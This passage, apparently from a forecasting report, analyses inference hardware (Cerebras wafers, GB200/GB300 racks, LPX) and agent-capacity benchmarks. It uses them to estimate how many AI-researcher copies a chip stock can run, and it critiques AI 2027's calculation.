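*How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains that the links between wafers are too slow for tensor or expert parallelism across wafers, so Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism. Each wafer holds a few whole layers and the part of every session's history that belongs to those layers.

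The table applies this layout to Kimi K2.6, whose 61 layers take about 8.2 GB each.

| Layers per wafer | Wafers | Sessions of 88,000 tokens | Sessions of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | 38 |
| 3 | 21 | 130 | 88 |
| 2 | 31 | 270 | 190 |
| 1 | 61 | 710 | 490 |

At the 590 GB that the model's published dimensions imply, five layers no longer fit on a wafer and the minimum becomes 16.

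Chieng works through the same problem for Kimi K3, at about 16 GB per layer. Two linear-attention layers fit on one wafer because they keep only a small fixed state for each session. Each of the 24 full-attention layers needs its own wafer, which leaves 28 GB on that wafer for session histories. The model takes 59 wafers in total. At the cache size given earlier, they would hold roughly 200 sessions of 256,000 tokens, while a single GB200 rack could hold up to 3,800.

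SemiAnalysis estimates in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) that DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 20 wafers at a context of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The 40 wafers would cost over $20 million and draw 1 MW, or around $80,000 and 4 kW per simultaneous request.

How much this matters depends on how long agents' histories are. According to Xie, Nanos and Kan, Cerebras plans for an average of 64,000 tokens per request. In SemiAnalysis' sample of about 432,000 requests from coding agents, the median was 96,300 tokens, and almost half exceeded 128,000, the most that Cerebras' public service accepted at the time. Xie, Nanos and Kan suspect that Cerebras' average is low because its customers could not send requests above that limit.

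### Few copies, many tokens

A GB200 rack contains at most 2.7 wafers' worth of processor silicon, not counting its HBM. For each wafer's worth of silicon, the rack can hold about 1,600 histories of 88,000 tokens and keep about 430 copies writing at 35 tokens per second. The 31-wafer layout holds about nine histories per wafer.

The gap in total output is much smaller, because each copy on the wafers generates tokens much faster. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras, nearly seven times the speed of GPU clouds. At that speed, 270 sessions would generate about 265,000 tokens per second. Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 Cerebras systems cost as much as five GB300 racks, so 31 would cost as much as about six and a half. Those racks could run about 7,500 copies at 35 tokens per second without speculative decoding, for almost the same total output,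 or up to 28,000 with it.

That comparison probably makes the wafers look better than they are, because the 981 figure may come from a lightly loaded system. Still, it suggests SRAM chips are much worse at hosting many copies than at producing many tokens.

Agents that are waiting for tools don't have to take up SRAM either. Each Cerebras system comes with a separate server that can hold their histories in 6 TB of ordinary memory. Loading the specimen step's 4.2 GB back into SRAM would take about a millisecond if all 31 wafers used their full link speed, and Xie and colleagues estimate that typical transfers take several milliseconds. Both times are short compared with the 0.22 seconds it then takes to write the step's 214 output tokens.

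If the tools take about nine seconds, as the *TraceLab* proportions imply at ordinary speeds, one slot in SRAM could serve about 43 agents in turn. The 31 wafers could then support over 8,000 agents, although reloading their histories would use more than four fifths of the wafers' link bandwidth. This is an upper limit because it assumes perfect scheduling and leaves prefill to other chips.

### Dividing the work with HBM chips

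SRAM chips and GPUs have nearly opposite strengths, so their makers have begun to combine them. One method is to run prefill on GPUs and send the resulting KV cache to SRAM chips for decode.

*Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that moving prefill to AMD GPUs raised a live service's throughput per megawatt fivefold at the same writing speed. The service runs gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. Prefill had presumably been taking most of the wafers' time. The gain may be smaller for agents whose earlier input is already cached, and their histories still have to fit in SRAM during decode.

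Nvidia's LPX design splits each layer instead. According to the company's description, reproduced by SemiWiki, the LPUs run the expert layers and Rubin GPUs do the rest, including attention. The expert weights then sit in SRAM and the histories in HBM. Four LPX racks could hold Kimi K2.6's weights, which would leave a Vera Rubin rack's 20.7 TB of HBM free for about 6,700 histories of 88,000 tokens.

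They could not all run fast, though. A copy writing 1,000 tokens per second has to read its 3.1 GB history 1,000 times a second, which takes 3.1 TB/s of bandwidth. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* gives the Rubin chip's bandwidth as 22 TB/s. That is enough for seven such copies per chip, or about 500 per rack. The chips would also have to complete each layer, including the exchange between GPU and LPU, in about 16 microseconds. Sparse or linear attention would ease the bandwidth limit considerably.

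Buyers of mixed systems risk ending up with the wrong ratio of prefill to decode hardware. Xie and colleagues point out that this ratio is fixed once the order is signed, while an operator with only GPUs can reassign them as the work changes. Reasoning models increased the need for decode, and then agents' cached histories reduced the need for prefill. Zhao and Liu argue that operators could rebalance a fully divided system within one hardware generation, but their argument relies on future optical links that let processors share distant memory. With today's links, Xie and colleagues' concern seems more relevant.

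### Speeds in use

OpenAI has made the largest commitment to Cerebras, agreeing in December 2025 to buy 750 MW of computing capacity for delivery over 2026–2028, with an option on another 1.25 GW. The first result was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark in February 2026, a coding model with a 128,000-token limit that generated over 1,000 tokens per second, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. Xie and colleagues describe Spark as a model with the gpt-oss-120b design, trained on outputs of the full GPT-5.3-Codex and less than a tenth of its size. Spark's speed is therefore little evidence of how fast frontier models would run.

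OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 13, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports that a limited group of customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. mtslive's *The Sol Also Rises* compares this with about 100 tokens per second for Codex's fast mode and 150 for the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The 750 figure is also slightly higher than the 670 tokens per second that AI 2027 assumes for each of its million copies, which run mostly on specialised inference chips.

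Cerebras (2026) says Sol runs with the same weights, precision and context configuration as on OpenAI's standard service. Xie and colleagues had expected OpenAI to cut the context limit from a million tokens to 256,000 to save SRAM. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the standard service also has the lower limit or few users send very long histories.

According to 3DTested (2026), Nvidia struck a $20 billion licensing and hiring deal with Groq on December 24, 2025, and unveiled the Groq 3 chip in March 2026. On August 24, Nvidia announced that the LPX was in full production, with the cloud company Nebius as its first adopter. In a test by Artificial Analysis, the LPX ran Gemma 4 31B at 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context. That is fast for such a long context, but the model has about a thirtieth as many weights as Kimi K2.6.

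More deployments followed in the autumn. The cloud company Gimlet plans 100 MW of Cerebras capacity alongside GPUs and is aiming for up to 3,000 tokens per second (Lagonsin, 2026, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*). On December 1, NVIDIA and Cerebras announced a joint system in which GB300 racks handle prefill and Cerebras CS-3s handle decode.

Memory bandwidth no longer explains the speeds of these systems. At 981 tokens per second, Kimi K2.6 takes about a millisecond per token. Reading all the weights once would take 24 microseconds, and passing through 31 wafers at 5 microseconds each would add about 155. The rest of the millisecond probably goes to arithmetic and moving results between cores, since each layer has to finish before the next can start.

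The CS-4 should help with all of this because it doubles the clock speed and cuts the delay between wafers to as little as 2 microseconds. In August, Xie and colleagues expected frontier models to run at nearly 4,000 tokens per second on the CS-4 and 2,000 on the CS-3. The CS-3 estimate is well above the 750 and 981 tokens per second reported so far, so the CS-4 estimate may also be too high. Cerebras claims a 30-fold advantage over GPUs based on gpt-oss-120b, but does not name the GPU systems.

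### How much sooner the work is finished

Faster decoding shortens only the time an agent spends writing. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

In this formula, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and k is how many times faster it becomes. If an agent spends half its time waiting and its decoding becomes ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. An hour of work then takes 33 minutes, 30 of them spent waiting. Doubling the decoding speed again would save only another minute and a half.

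| Share of time spent writing | Example | Gain from tenfold decoding | Gain if writing took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Mostly reasoning, few tools | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50% | Half writing, half waiting | 1.8 | 2 |
| 40% | *TraceLab* coding sessions | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 33% | 20 minutes' work, then a 40-minute experiment | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10% | Long training runs | 1.1 | 1.1 |

(The *TraceLab* row treats all model time as writing, which slightly overstates the gain.)

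Cerebras has published measurements for whole tasks. Sol Ultrafast finished a sample of GDPval tasks, which include legal, financial and engineering documents, 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic problems, it was 6.9 times as fast. If decoding was 14 times as fast, it must have taken about 88% of the original time on the GDPval tasks and 92% on the exam. An AI researcher that runs tests and trains models would spend a much smaller share of its time decoding, so these results are close to a best case.

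A lab could shorten the waiting time by running tests on more processors or training smaller models in its experiments. An agent can also plan the next experiment or check the code while one runs, so less of the waiting time is wasted than the formula implies.

### Whether speed is worth paying for

The case for faster copies depends on research having steps that must be done in order. Suppose a project needs 100 rounds, each with an hour of writing and an hour of experiments, and every round builds on the last result. One ordinary copy takes 200 hours. Ten ordinary copies could try ten variants in each round, but they would still need 200 hours. One copy that decodes ten times as fast would take 110 hours, with 10 for writing and 100 for experiments.

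OpenAI says its researchers used to launch a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast lets them go through several iterations in a working day. This is the most direct evidence of the effect on research, but it is an anecdote from a company with a stake in the supplier, Cerebras. Xie and colleagues calculate that OpenAI could end up owning up to 12% of Cerebras. Generating tokens faster does not shorten a training run, so the gain must come from experiments in which the model's own work took up much of the night.

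Customers value speed. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6. Many of its engineers declined to move to the more capable Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode, even though Opus 4.6's fast mode was by then only about 1.75 times the standard speed, down from 2.5. But these engineers were waiting at a screen for the output. Nobody waits that way for an autonomous researcher, so the value of its speed depends on how soon the lab needs the result.

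The extra hardware is easier to justify for a few copies than for many. On the Kimi K2.6 figures, a token from the wafers takes one to four times as much hardware as one from GB300 racks. For an agent that spends half its time waiting, running on the wafers would nearly halve the time to finish. If the work divides into independent parts, two ordinary copies achieve the same speedup with no extra hardware per token.

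Computing power for experiments may limit research more than the researchers' thinking speed does. AI 2027 projects that a leading company will spend 35% of its computing resources on experiments and 6% on running its AI researchers. Faster researchers would then spend more of their time waiting to run experiments, unless they used the extra thinking to choose better ones. A lab might reasonably run a few copies on SRAM chips, to direct the research and work on whatever is holding up the rest, and run the others on GPUs.

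## Indices and benchmarks that count agents per chip

Most published counts of AI chips use H100-equivalents, which measure only arithmetic speed. In 2026 several organisations began publishing figures based on agent workloads instead. Some of these differ from the H100-equivalent count by a factor of ten or more.

### How H100-equivalents work

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the conversion on peak 8-bit arithmetic speed:

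H100-equivalents = number of chips × the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979 TFLOP/s

Dividing a chip's speed by the H100's speed, as listed in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, gives its H100-equivalents. By about the start of 2026, the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The table compares the conversion factors, derived from Epoch AI's sales data, with the chipmakers' memory figures.

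| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory capacity, H100 = 1 | Memory bandwidth, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as less than a sixth of an H100 although it has more memory and more memory bandwidth. The H800, an earlier chip for the same market, counts as a full H100 although its links to other chips run at less than half the speed.

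Epoch AI's sales data combine the H100 and H200, so they don't show exactly how much fast memory was sold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 of these chips in the third quarter of 2024. Their total fast memory would be 63 PB if all were H100s and 112 PB if all were H200s. That range is proportionally wider than Epoch AI's uncertainty about the number of chips, which runs from 676,000 to 930,000.

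The unit is less misleading for small models. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reproduces guidance from Amazon's cloud division in which the H200's throughput is only about 9% higher than the H100's. The comparison includes a chip with just 24 GB of memory, so the model was presumably small enough to leave plenty of memory free on both the H100 and the H200.

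A count of chips also leaves out how the owner connects and uses them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai* argues that the same accelerators can have very different capabilities in different configurations. Its example is a cluster that runs prefill and decode on separate chips, which makes better use of arithmetic and bandwidth without changing the peak figure for either.

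### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index in November 2026. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index's unit is the GB300-equivalent. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agent workloads it modeled, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. Fifteen million H100s would therefore equal 6 million GB300s by 8-bit speed, but only about 600,000 by the index.

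The factor of 25 is far larger than the GB300's advantage on any single specification in the table, which is at most 3.6. The memory left after loading the weights helps explain the difference. In the running example, Kimi K2.6's weights take 500 GB of the 640 GB on a server with eight H100s. The remaining 140 GB holds about 45 histories of 88,000 tokens, or six per chip. A GB300 rack holds 6,500, or 90 per chip, which is 16 times as many. With the weights at 590 GB, the H100 server has room for only two histories per chip, and the ratio rises to 45.

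The ratio is this sensitive because the weights nearly fill the older server. Joining two H100 servers would make room for about 16 histories per chip and cut the GB300's advantage to less than sixfold, though the slower network between the servers would reduce speed somewhat. For a model with negligible weights, the capacity advantage would be 3.6-fold. The index figure therefore applies only to models about as large as the ones Epoch AI had in mind, and is not a fixed ratio between the two chips.

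The index also gives different values to chips that an H100-equivalent count treats as identical. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the modeled capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although both use the same silicon. This is consistent with the earlier estimate for Kimi K2.6 that a GB200 rack runs 1.5 to 2.8 times as many copies as the same number of B200s in separate servers. The index also implies that a B300 in an ordinary server has the capacity of about 13 H100s, so the larger rack accounts for much less of the gain over an H100 than the newer chip does.

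### Why agent capacity grew faster than arithmetic

Epoch AI then applied the index to its sales data. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average agent capacity per unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore rose about 1.8-fold.

Nexithon Technologies attributes this partly to serving software, but a change in the mix of chips would be enough to explain it. Suppose the only chips were H100s and GB300s, and GB300s supplied 20% of the world's 8-bit capacity at the start of the year and 59% of what buyers added. On the index, a unit of GB300 arithmetic supports ten times as many agents as a unit of H100 arithmetic (25 ÷ 2.5), so agent capacity would grow 4.6-fold, from 2.8 to 12.9. The real mix also includes Google's and Amazon's chips and many B300s in small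 servers, but a shift of this size is plausible. Epoch AI reports that the B300 alone came to account for most of the computing capacity that Nvidia sold.

Scaling a count of copies by the growth in H100-equivalents would have given a figure too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year. Applying the same correction every year would be a mistake, because the growth rates of copies and H100-equivalents should converge once most of the world's chips are in large Blackwell racks. They should then stay close until another generation changes the ratio of copies to H100-equivalents again.

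### How AA-AgentPerf counts agents

An index of agents per chip relies on a model of how servers behave, whereas AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, counts agents on real machines. It replays sessions in which agents built on open models resolved issues in public code repositories, in more than a dozen programming languages. Sessions have up to 200 turns and 131,000 input tokens. The replay includes the delays while tools run, so an agent counts even when it is waiting.

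Artificial Analysis keeps the test sessions private and gives participants a sample for tuning. It allows prefix caching, speculative decoding and separate prefill chips because commercial providers use all of these. It also checks accuracy so that participants can't increase capacity by giving worse answers.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a system has to meet one of three levels of service:

| Tier | Output speed that three quarters of requests must reach | Wait for the first token, for 95% of requests |
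|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | At most 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | At most 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 tokens per second | At most 3 seconds |

The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches for the maximum between the last success and the first failure. If a server passes with 64 agents and fails with 128, the next trial uses 96. The test takes measurements only after all the agents have been active for at least 30 seconds. Engineers call this kind of figure "goodput", meaning output that arrives within the promised time. Raw throughput can keep rising with more agents, even after most of them have become too slow to be useful.

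Forkast reported the first results at 20 tokens per second. The main figure is agents per megawatt, so the last column estimates agents per chip by assuming each chip drew its full rated power. Chips usually draw somewhat less, which would make these estimates too high.

| System | Agents per megawatt | Rated power per chip | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 91,507 | 1.4 kW | Up to 128 |
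| H200 | About 4,600 | 0.7 kW | Up to 3 |
| Eight MI355Xs | 3,551 | 1.4 kW | Up to 5 |

(The H200 figure comes from Forkast's statement that the GB300 was roughly 20 times better.)

By these estimates, a GB300 rack served up to about 9,200 agents, whose histories were short for autonomous work, with a mean input of 27,000 tokens. In the AgentX benchmark, eight B300s ran 384 agents on the same model, or 48 per chip, with typical histories about three times as long. For AI researchers that work for days, the number per chip would presumably be closer to the AgentX figure or below it.

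The test now uses newer models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* page charted output per megawatt for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Because that model's cache is so small, memory capacity should affect the new results much less than it would affect results for Kimi K2.6.

### Which specification predicts the result

The GB300 and the MI355X have equal memory and bandwidth and nearly equal 8-bit speed, but the GB300 served 26 times as many agents per megawatt. The table shows each chip's advantage over the H200.

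| Advantage over the H200 | GB300 in a rack | MI355X in a server |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip at 20 tokens per second | About 40 | About 1.6 |
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| FLOP/s in the fastest format | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Memory capacity | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Memory in the whole scale-up domain | 18 | 2.0 |
| Bandwidth in the whole scale-up domain | 15 | 1.7 |

At this tier, memory bandwidth best predicts the difference in agents per chip between the H200 and the MI355X. This is the fairer comparison because both chips were in ordinary servers that Artificial Analysis configured itself. No per-chip figure comes close to predicting the GB300's lead over the H200. Totals for the GB300's whole domain come much closer, but they still explain less than half of that lead.

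The domain matters so much because a server with a large batch has to read nearly all of the model's weights on every pass, however many agents it runs. V4 Pro's weights take up at least 0.8 TB. The next table shows how much of each machine's rated bandwidth these reads would use at each tier, with one output token per pass.

| Output speed | Bandwidth for weights | Eight H200s | Eight MI355Xs or B300s | GB300 rack |
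|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second | 16 TB/s | 42% | 25% | 3% |
| 60 tokens per second | 48 TB/s | 125% | 75% | 8% |
| 180 tokens per second | 144 TB/s | 375% | 225% | 25% |

Servers reached only about 30% of their rated bandwidth in Epoch AI's fit to real benchmark runs. At that rate, eight H200s can't read all the weights 20 times a second. They can reach the target with a small batch, which uses fewer experts, or with speculative decoding. This fits the low H200 result, which works out to about 26 agents per server.

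At 60 tokens per second, total bandwidth in the domain should be an even better guide than at 20, because reading the weights takes up a larger share of a small server's bandwidth. Even with speculative decoding at three tokens per pass, an H200 server would need 42% of its rated bandwidth to read all the weights. Real servers reached 30%, so the H200 server could meet this target only with a small batch. Memory capacity should matter less, since a smaller batch needs room for fewer histories.

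At 180 tokens per second, each token has to arrive within 5.6 milliseconds. The fixed delay in Epoch AI's fit is 5 milliseconds per token, which leaves about 0.6 milliseconds for reading data from memory unless speculative decoding spreads the delay over several tokens. The best predictor at this tier is probably how quickly the chips and their software can start each piece of work and exchange results, which specification sheets don't list. Among the figures they do list, domain bandwidth should still be the best predictor, and peak FLOP/s should be nearly useless.

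The limit on time to first token can change the ranking at any tier. The wait depends on arithmetic speed, because a server that has lost an agent's history must prefill all of it again before replying, and on storage for keeping those histories. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which ran 512 coding sessions on eight B300s for eight hours at a time. With histories only in HBM, 60% of the prefill work was repetition, and 44% of successful requests got a first token within five seconds. Adding shared SSD storage raised that to 97% and increased output per chip 3.7-fold. The eight chips would have met the five-second target in AA-AgentPerf's middle tier only with the added storage. WEKA sells such storage, but the result is consistent with the other evidence on keeping agents' histories.

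### MLPerf's agentic tests

Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* that MLPerf, the chip industry's long-standing set of benchmarks, added an agentic test in September with MLPerf Inference v6.1. A separate suite, MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, followed in November. Its published results cover a range of loads.

NVIDIA says its workload mixes coding sessions and business workflows. Among 230 sessions with more than ten model responses, the median context grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The test checks the model's tool calls against reference answers during the timed runs. A separate run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, checks whether the faster set-up can still complete whole tasks.

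Testing a range of loads is useful because one system can produce very different results. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Vera Rubin system produced 804 tokens per second in total when handling five requests at once and 48,929 when handling 1,536. Between those two loads, the speed of each request fell from 161 to 32 tokens per second, and the wait for a first token among the slowest tenth of requests rose from at least 0.2 seconds to at least 9.2.

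In NVIDIA's provisional Kimi K3 results, Vera Rubin generates 1,294 tokens per second per chip and the GB300 generates 46. That is a factor of 28, an even larger lead than Vera Rubin has per kilowatt. The Rubin chip has only 2.75 times the memory bandwidth, so the GB300's very light load presumably accounts for much of the gap.

The same results show that applying figures from one benchmark to another is risky. NVIDIA's GB300 submission works out to 800 simultaneous requests per megawatt, while AA-AgentPerf reports more than 91,000 agents per megawatt for the GB300. AA-AgentPerf uses a different model and a lower speed, and it counts agents that are waiting for tools. The power figures also cover different equipment. A forecaster who ignored these differences could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

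### How much depends on tuning

NVIDIA tuned its own Blackwell entries for AA-AgentPerf. Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and MI355X itself and warns that both may have more room to improve. It also saw configurations for V4 Pro improving almost daily. The 26-fold gap between the GB300 and the MI355X is therefore partly due to NVIDIA's engineers tuning the GB300, while an outside team tuned the MI355X with newer software.

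Software work by an outside company can raise throughput as much as a new generation of chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, tripled the peak throughput of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on B200s compared with vLLM. On the AgentX sessions, the B200s then beat every comparable published GB300 result. doubleAI sells this service and chose the comparison. But the B200 has less memory than the GB300 and is slower at 4-bit arithmetic, so the published GB300 results must have been some way below what the hardware allows.

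The best way to divide prefill and decode among chips also depends on the latency target. A paper on the TaiChi serving system, cited by Nexithon Technologies, found that running both on the same chips works better when the first token must come quickly and the rest can be slow, while separate chips work better when the first token can be slow and the rest must come quickly. TaiChi combines the two approaches and served up to 40% more requests on time than the best version of either.

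Measured results can be above or below what the simple bandwidth calculation predicts. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares the two racks on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GB300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed and costs 1.2 times as much per hour, so faster arithmetic could explain a gain of at most 1.25 times per dollar. Both racks have the same bandwidth, so the bandwidth calculation predicts a 17% loss per dollar. The largest measured gain was 2.31 times. SemiAnalysis attributes it to memory capacity, which allowed the GB300 to use a wider layout of prefill and decode chips that did not fit on the GB200. The average gain may be much smaller, but this result is evidence against treating the two racks as equal whenever bandwidth appears to be the limit, as the calculation for Kimi K2.6 does.

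AA-AgentPerf's power figure leaves out CPUs, networking and cooling, so a data centre would run fewer agents per megawatt than the benchmark suggests. All of these tests also use open models. A leading lab would run its own models on software its engineers have tuned for them, and the ratio between two chips could be quite different there, especially if its models are larger or store their histories differently.

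## Working out the number of copies from a chip stock

AA-AgentPerf and AgentX measure how many agents one machine can serve. To count the copies a company or country could run, a forecaster also needs to know how many machines it has and how many of them would go to AI researchers. The calculation goes in this order:

1. **Chips available.** Count the chips in operation and note which machines they are in, since a chip in a 72-chip rack can host more copies than the same chip in a small server.
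2. **Share given to agents.** Leave out the chips that the owner needs for training, experiments and customers.
3. **Model size.** The total number of weights determines how much memory the model takes up and how much the chips read on each pass. The number of active weights determines the arithmetic per token.
4. **History length.** Multiply it by the cache size per token to get the memory each copy needs.
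5. **Cache hit rate.** Use it to work out how many new input tokens the server has to prefill for each token a copy writes.
6. **Speed per copy.** Divide it by the average number of tokens per pass to get the passes needed per second.
7. **Smallest limit.** Work out how many copies per machine the memory capacity, bandwidth, arithmetic speed and links each allow. Take the smallest number and multiply it by the number of machines given to agents.

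### Every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025

Epoch AI's estimate of token output covers 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, all running Kimi K2.6. These racks make up about 40% of the world's AI computing supply by arithmetic speed. Dividing the estimated output by 35 tokens per second gives the number of copies in the table.

| New input per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Copies | Copies per rack |
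|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 11,900 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

The shortest length is close to the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That average is about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Epoch AI chose 25,000 because two sources give roughly that average for coding agents, and 128,000 because coding sessions often grow much longer than the average. The longest input is 16 times as long as the shortest and reduces the number of copies by a factor of 40. The drop is so steep because nothing is cached, so the server has to prefill every request in full.

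Prefix caching removes most of that work. Quilici and colleagues report a cache hit rate above 95% for the AgentX sessions. The next table shows how many copies each resource allows across all 48,000 racks, based on the earlier worked turn with 128,000 tokens of history and 1,000 of output. The calculation uses Epoch AI's measured efficiencies for arithmetic and bandwidth and does not include speculative decoding.

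| Resource | Nothing cached | 95% cached |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 170 million | 170 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 38 million | 38 million |
| Arithmetic speed | **13 million** | 97 million |
| Links within the rack | 67 million | Over 1 billion |

Caching raises the count from about 14 million copies to 38 million, and bandwidth replaces arithmetic as the limit. If speculative decoding also tripled the tokens per pass, the count would rise to between 80 and 100 million, and arithmetic would become the limit again. The lower figure allows for rejected guesses. The count therefore depends on how the operator serves the model, even when the chips, model and history length stay the same.

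These are copies using the model at a given moment. If tools take 60% of each agent's time, as in the *TraceLab* sessions, 38 million active copies correspond to about 95 million open sessions, and the racks have enough memory for all their histories.

### From chips sold to chips available

Nobody could use all these racks for AI research, since some were not yet running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Of those, 16 million were operating if chips take three months to go into service, and 12 million if they take six. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year.

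Customers also use much of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Apple or Meta, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, compared with the 1.3 billion that the 38 million copies would produce.

Any one company controls a much smaller share. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had over 1 million and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about 5 million, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of them. OpenAI's figure comes from the data centre electrical capacity it disclosed, and the other figures are less certain.

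AI 2027 expects a leading company to use 6% of its computing resources to run AI researchers. The share is low because more researchers would be of little use without more computing power for their experiments. Six percent of OpenAI's stock is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A GB200 rack counts as 180 H100-equivalents, so this equals about 570 racks. At 1,160 copies per rack, with histories of 88,000 tokens, OpenAI could have run about 660,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second. This estimate is on the high side because some of OpenAI's chips were older, and older chips host fewer copies for the same arithmetic speed.

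The stock has grown a lot since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate and Blackwell racks kept their share of it, the 38 million copies would become about 95 million by the end of 2026. Li's 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity would be the wrong rate to use here, because part of it comes from newer chips displacing older ones, and this count contains no older chips. The count also leaves out Google's chips, shipments of which Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

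### The calculation in AI 2027

The AI 2027 forecast dates from April 2025, before most of this hardware was on sale. It describes memory bandwidth as the most direct measure of performance for running models, so it counts copies by bandwidth. Its unit of hardware is a hypothetical 2027 inference chip with as much silicon as 60 H100s and stacks of HBM mounted directly on top. The chip has 17.8 TB of memory, the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s, and 720 TB/s of bandwidth, equal to that of 200 H100s.

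To get the largest number of copies, the forecast puts one complete model on each chip. The model has 10 trillion weights, which take 5 TB at 4 bits. After a reserve of 1.8 TB, 11 TB remain for histories of 20,000 tokens each. The size of one history is:

20,000 tokens × 50,000 numbers × 250 layers × 2 (key and value) × 0.5 bytes × 0.1 = 25 GB

This leaves room for 440 sessions per chip, or 440,000 on 1,000 chips. Each pass reads all 16 TB of weights and histories, so each copy gets 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second.

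For the greatest speed, the forecast spreads each model over ten chips and gives it ten sessions. Each pass then reads 5.3 TB with ten times the bandwidth, which allows 1,350 tokens per second. A thousand chips run only 1,000 copies this way.

The divisions are correct, but several inputs need checking. The factor of 0.1, which appears only in a footnote, represents the memory saving from grouped-query attention. Without it, a history would take 250 GB and only 44 would fit on a chip. A tenfold saving is reasonable, since Llama 3 70B already achieved an eightfold one. The resulting cache is still large by current standards, at 1.25 MB per token, about 36 times as much as Kimi K2.6 needs.

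Another footnote describes the memory as 360 stacks of 24 GB, which would be 8.6 TB, about half the stated total. The 24 GB is probably a slip, because the forecast's figures for a future Nvidia chip imply 4 GB per layer of a stack. A 12-layer stack would then hold 48 GB, and 360 of them would hold 17.3 TB.

The more serious problem is arithmetic. Each output token takes two operations per weight, so 440 copies of a 10-trillion-weight model at 45 tokens per second need:

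440 × 45 × 2 × 10 trillion = 4 × 10^17 operations per second

A chip equal to 100 H100s does about 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits, or 4 × 10^17 at 4 bits if its speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. The copies would use all of that peak speed for decode, leaving nothing for prefill. At the 65% arithmetic efficiency that Epoch AI measured, the chip could run only about 290 copies. Counting by bandwidth leaves out this limit, which is especially tight here because the projected chip has twice as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as an H100.

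The scenario uses points between the two extremes. The forecast weights speed and copies roughly equally, a choice it describes as naive speculation. The last column of this table is the share of the chips' 4-bit peak that decode would need.

| Quarter of 2027 | Projected chips | Copies | Tokens per second each | Weights | Arithmetic needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
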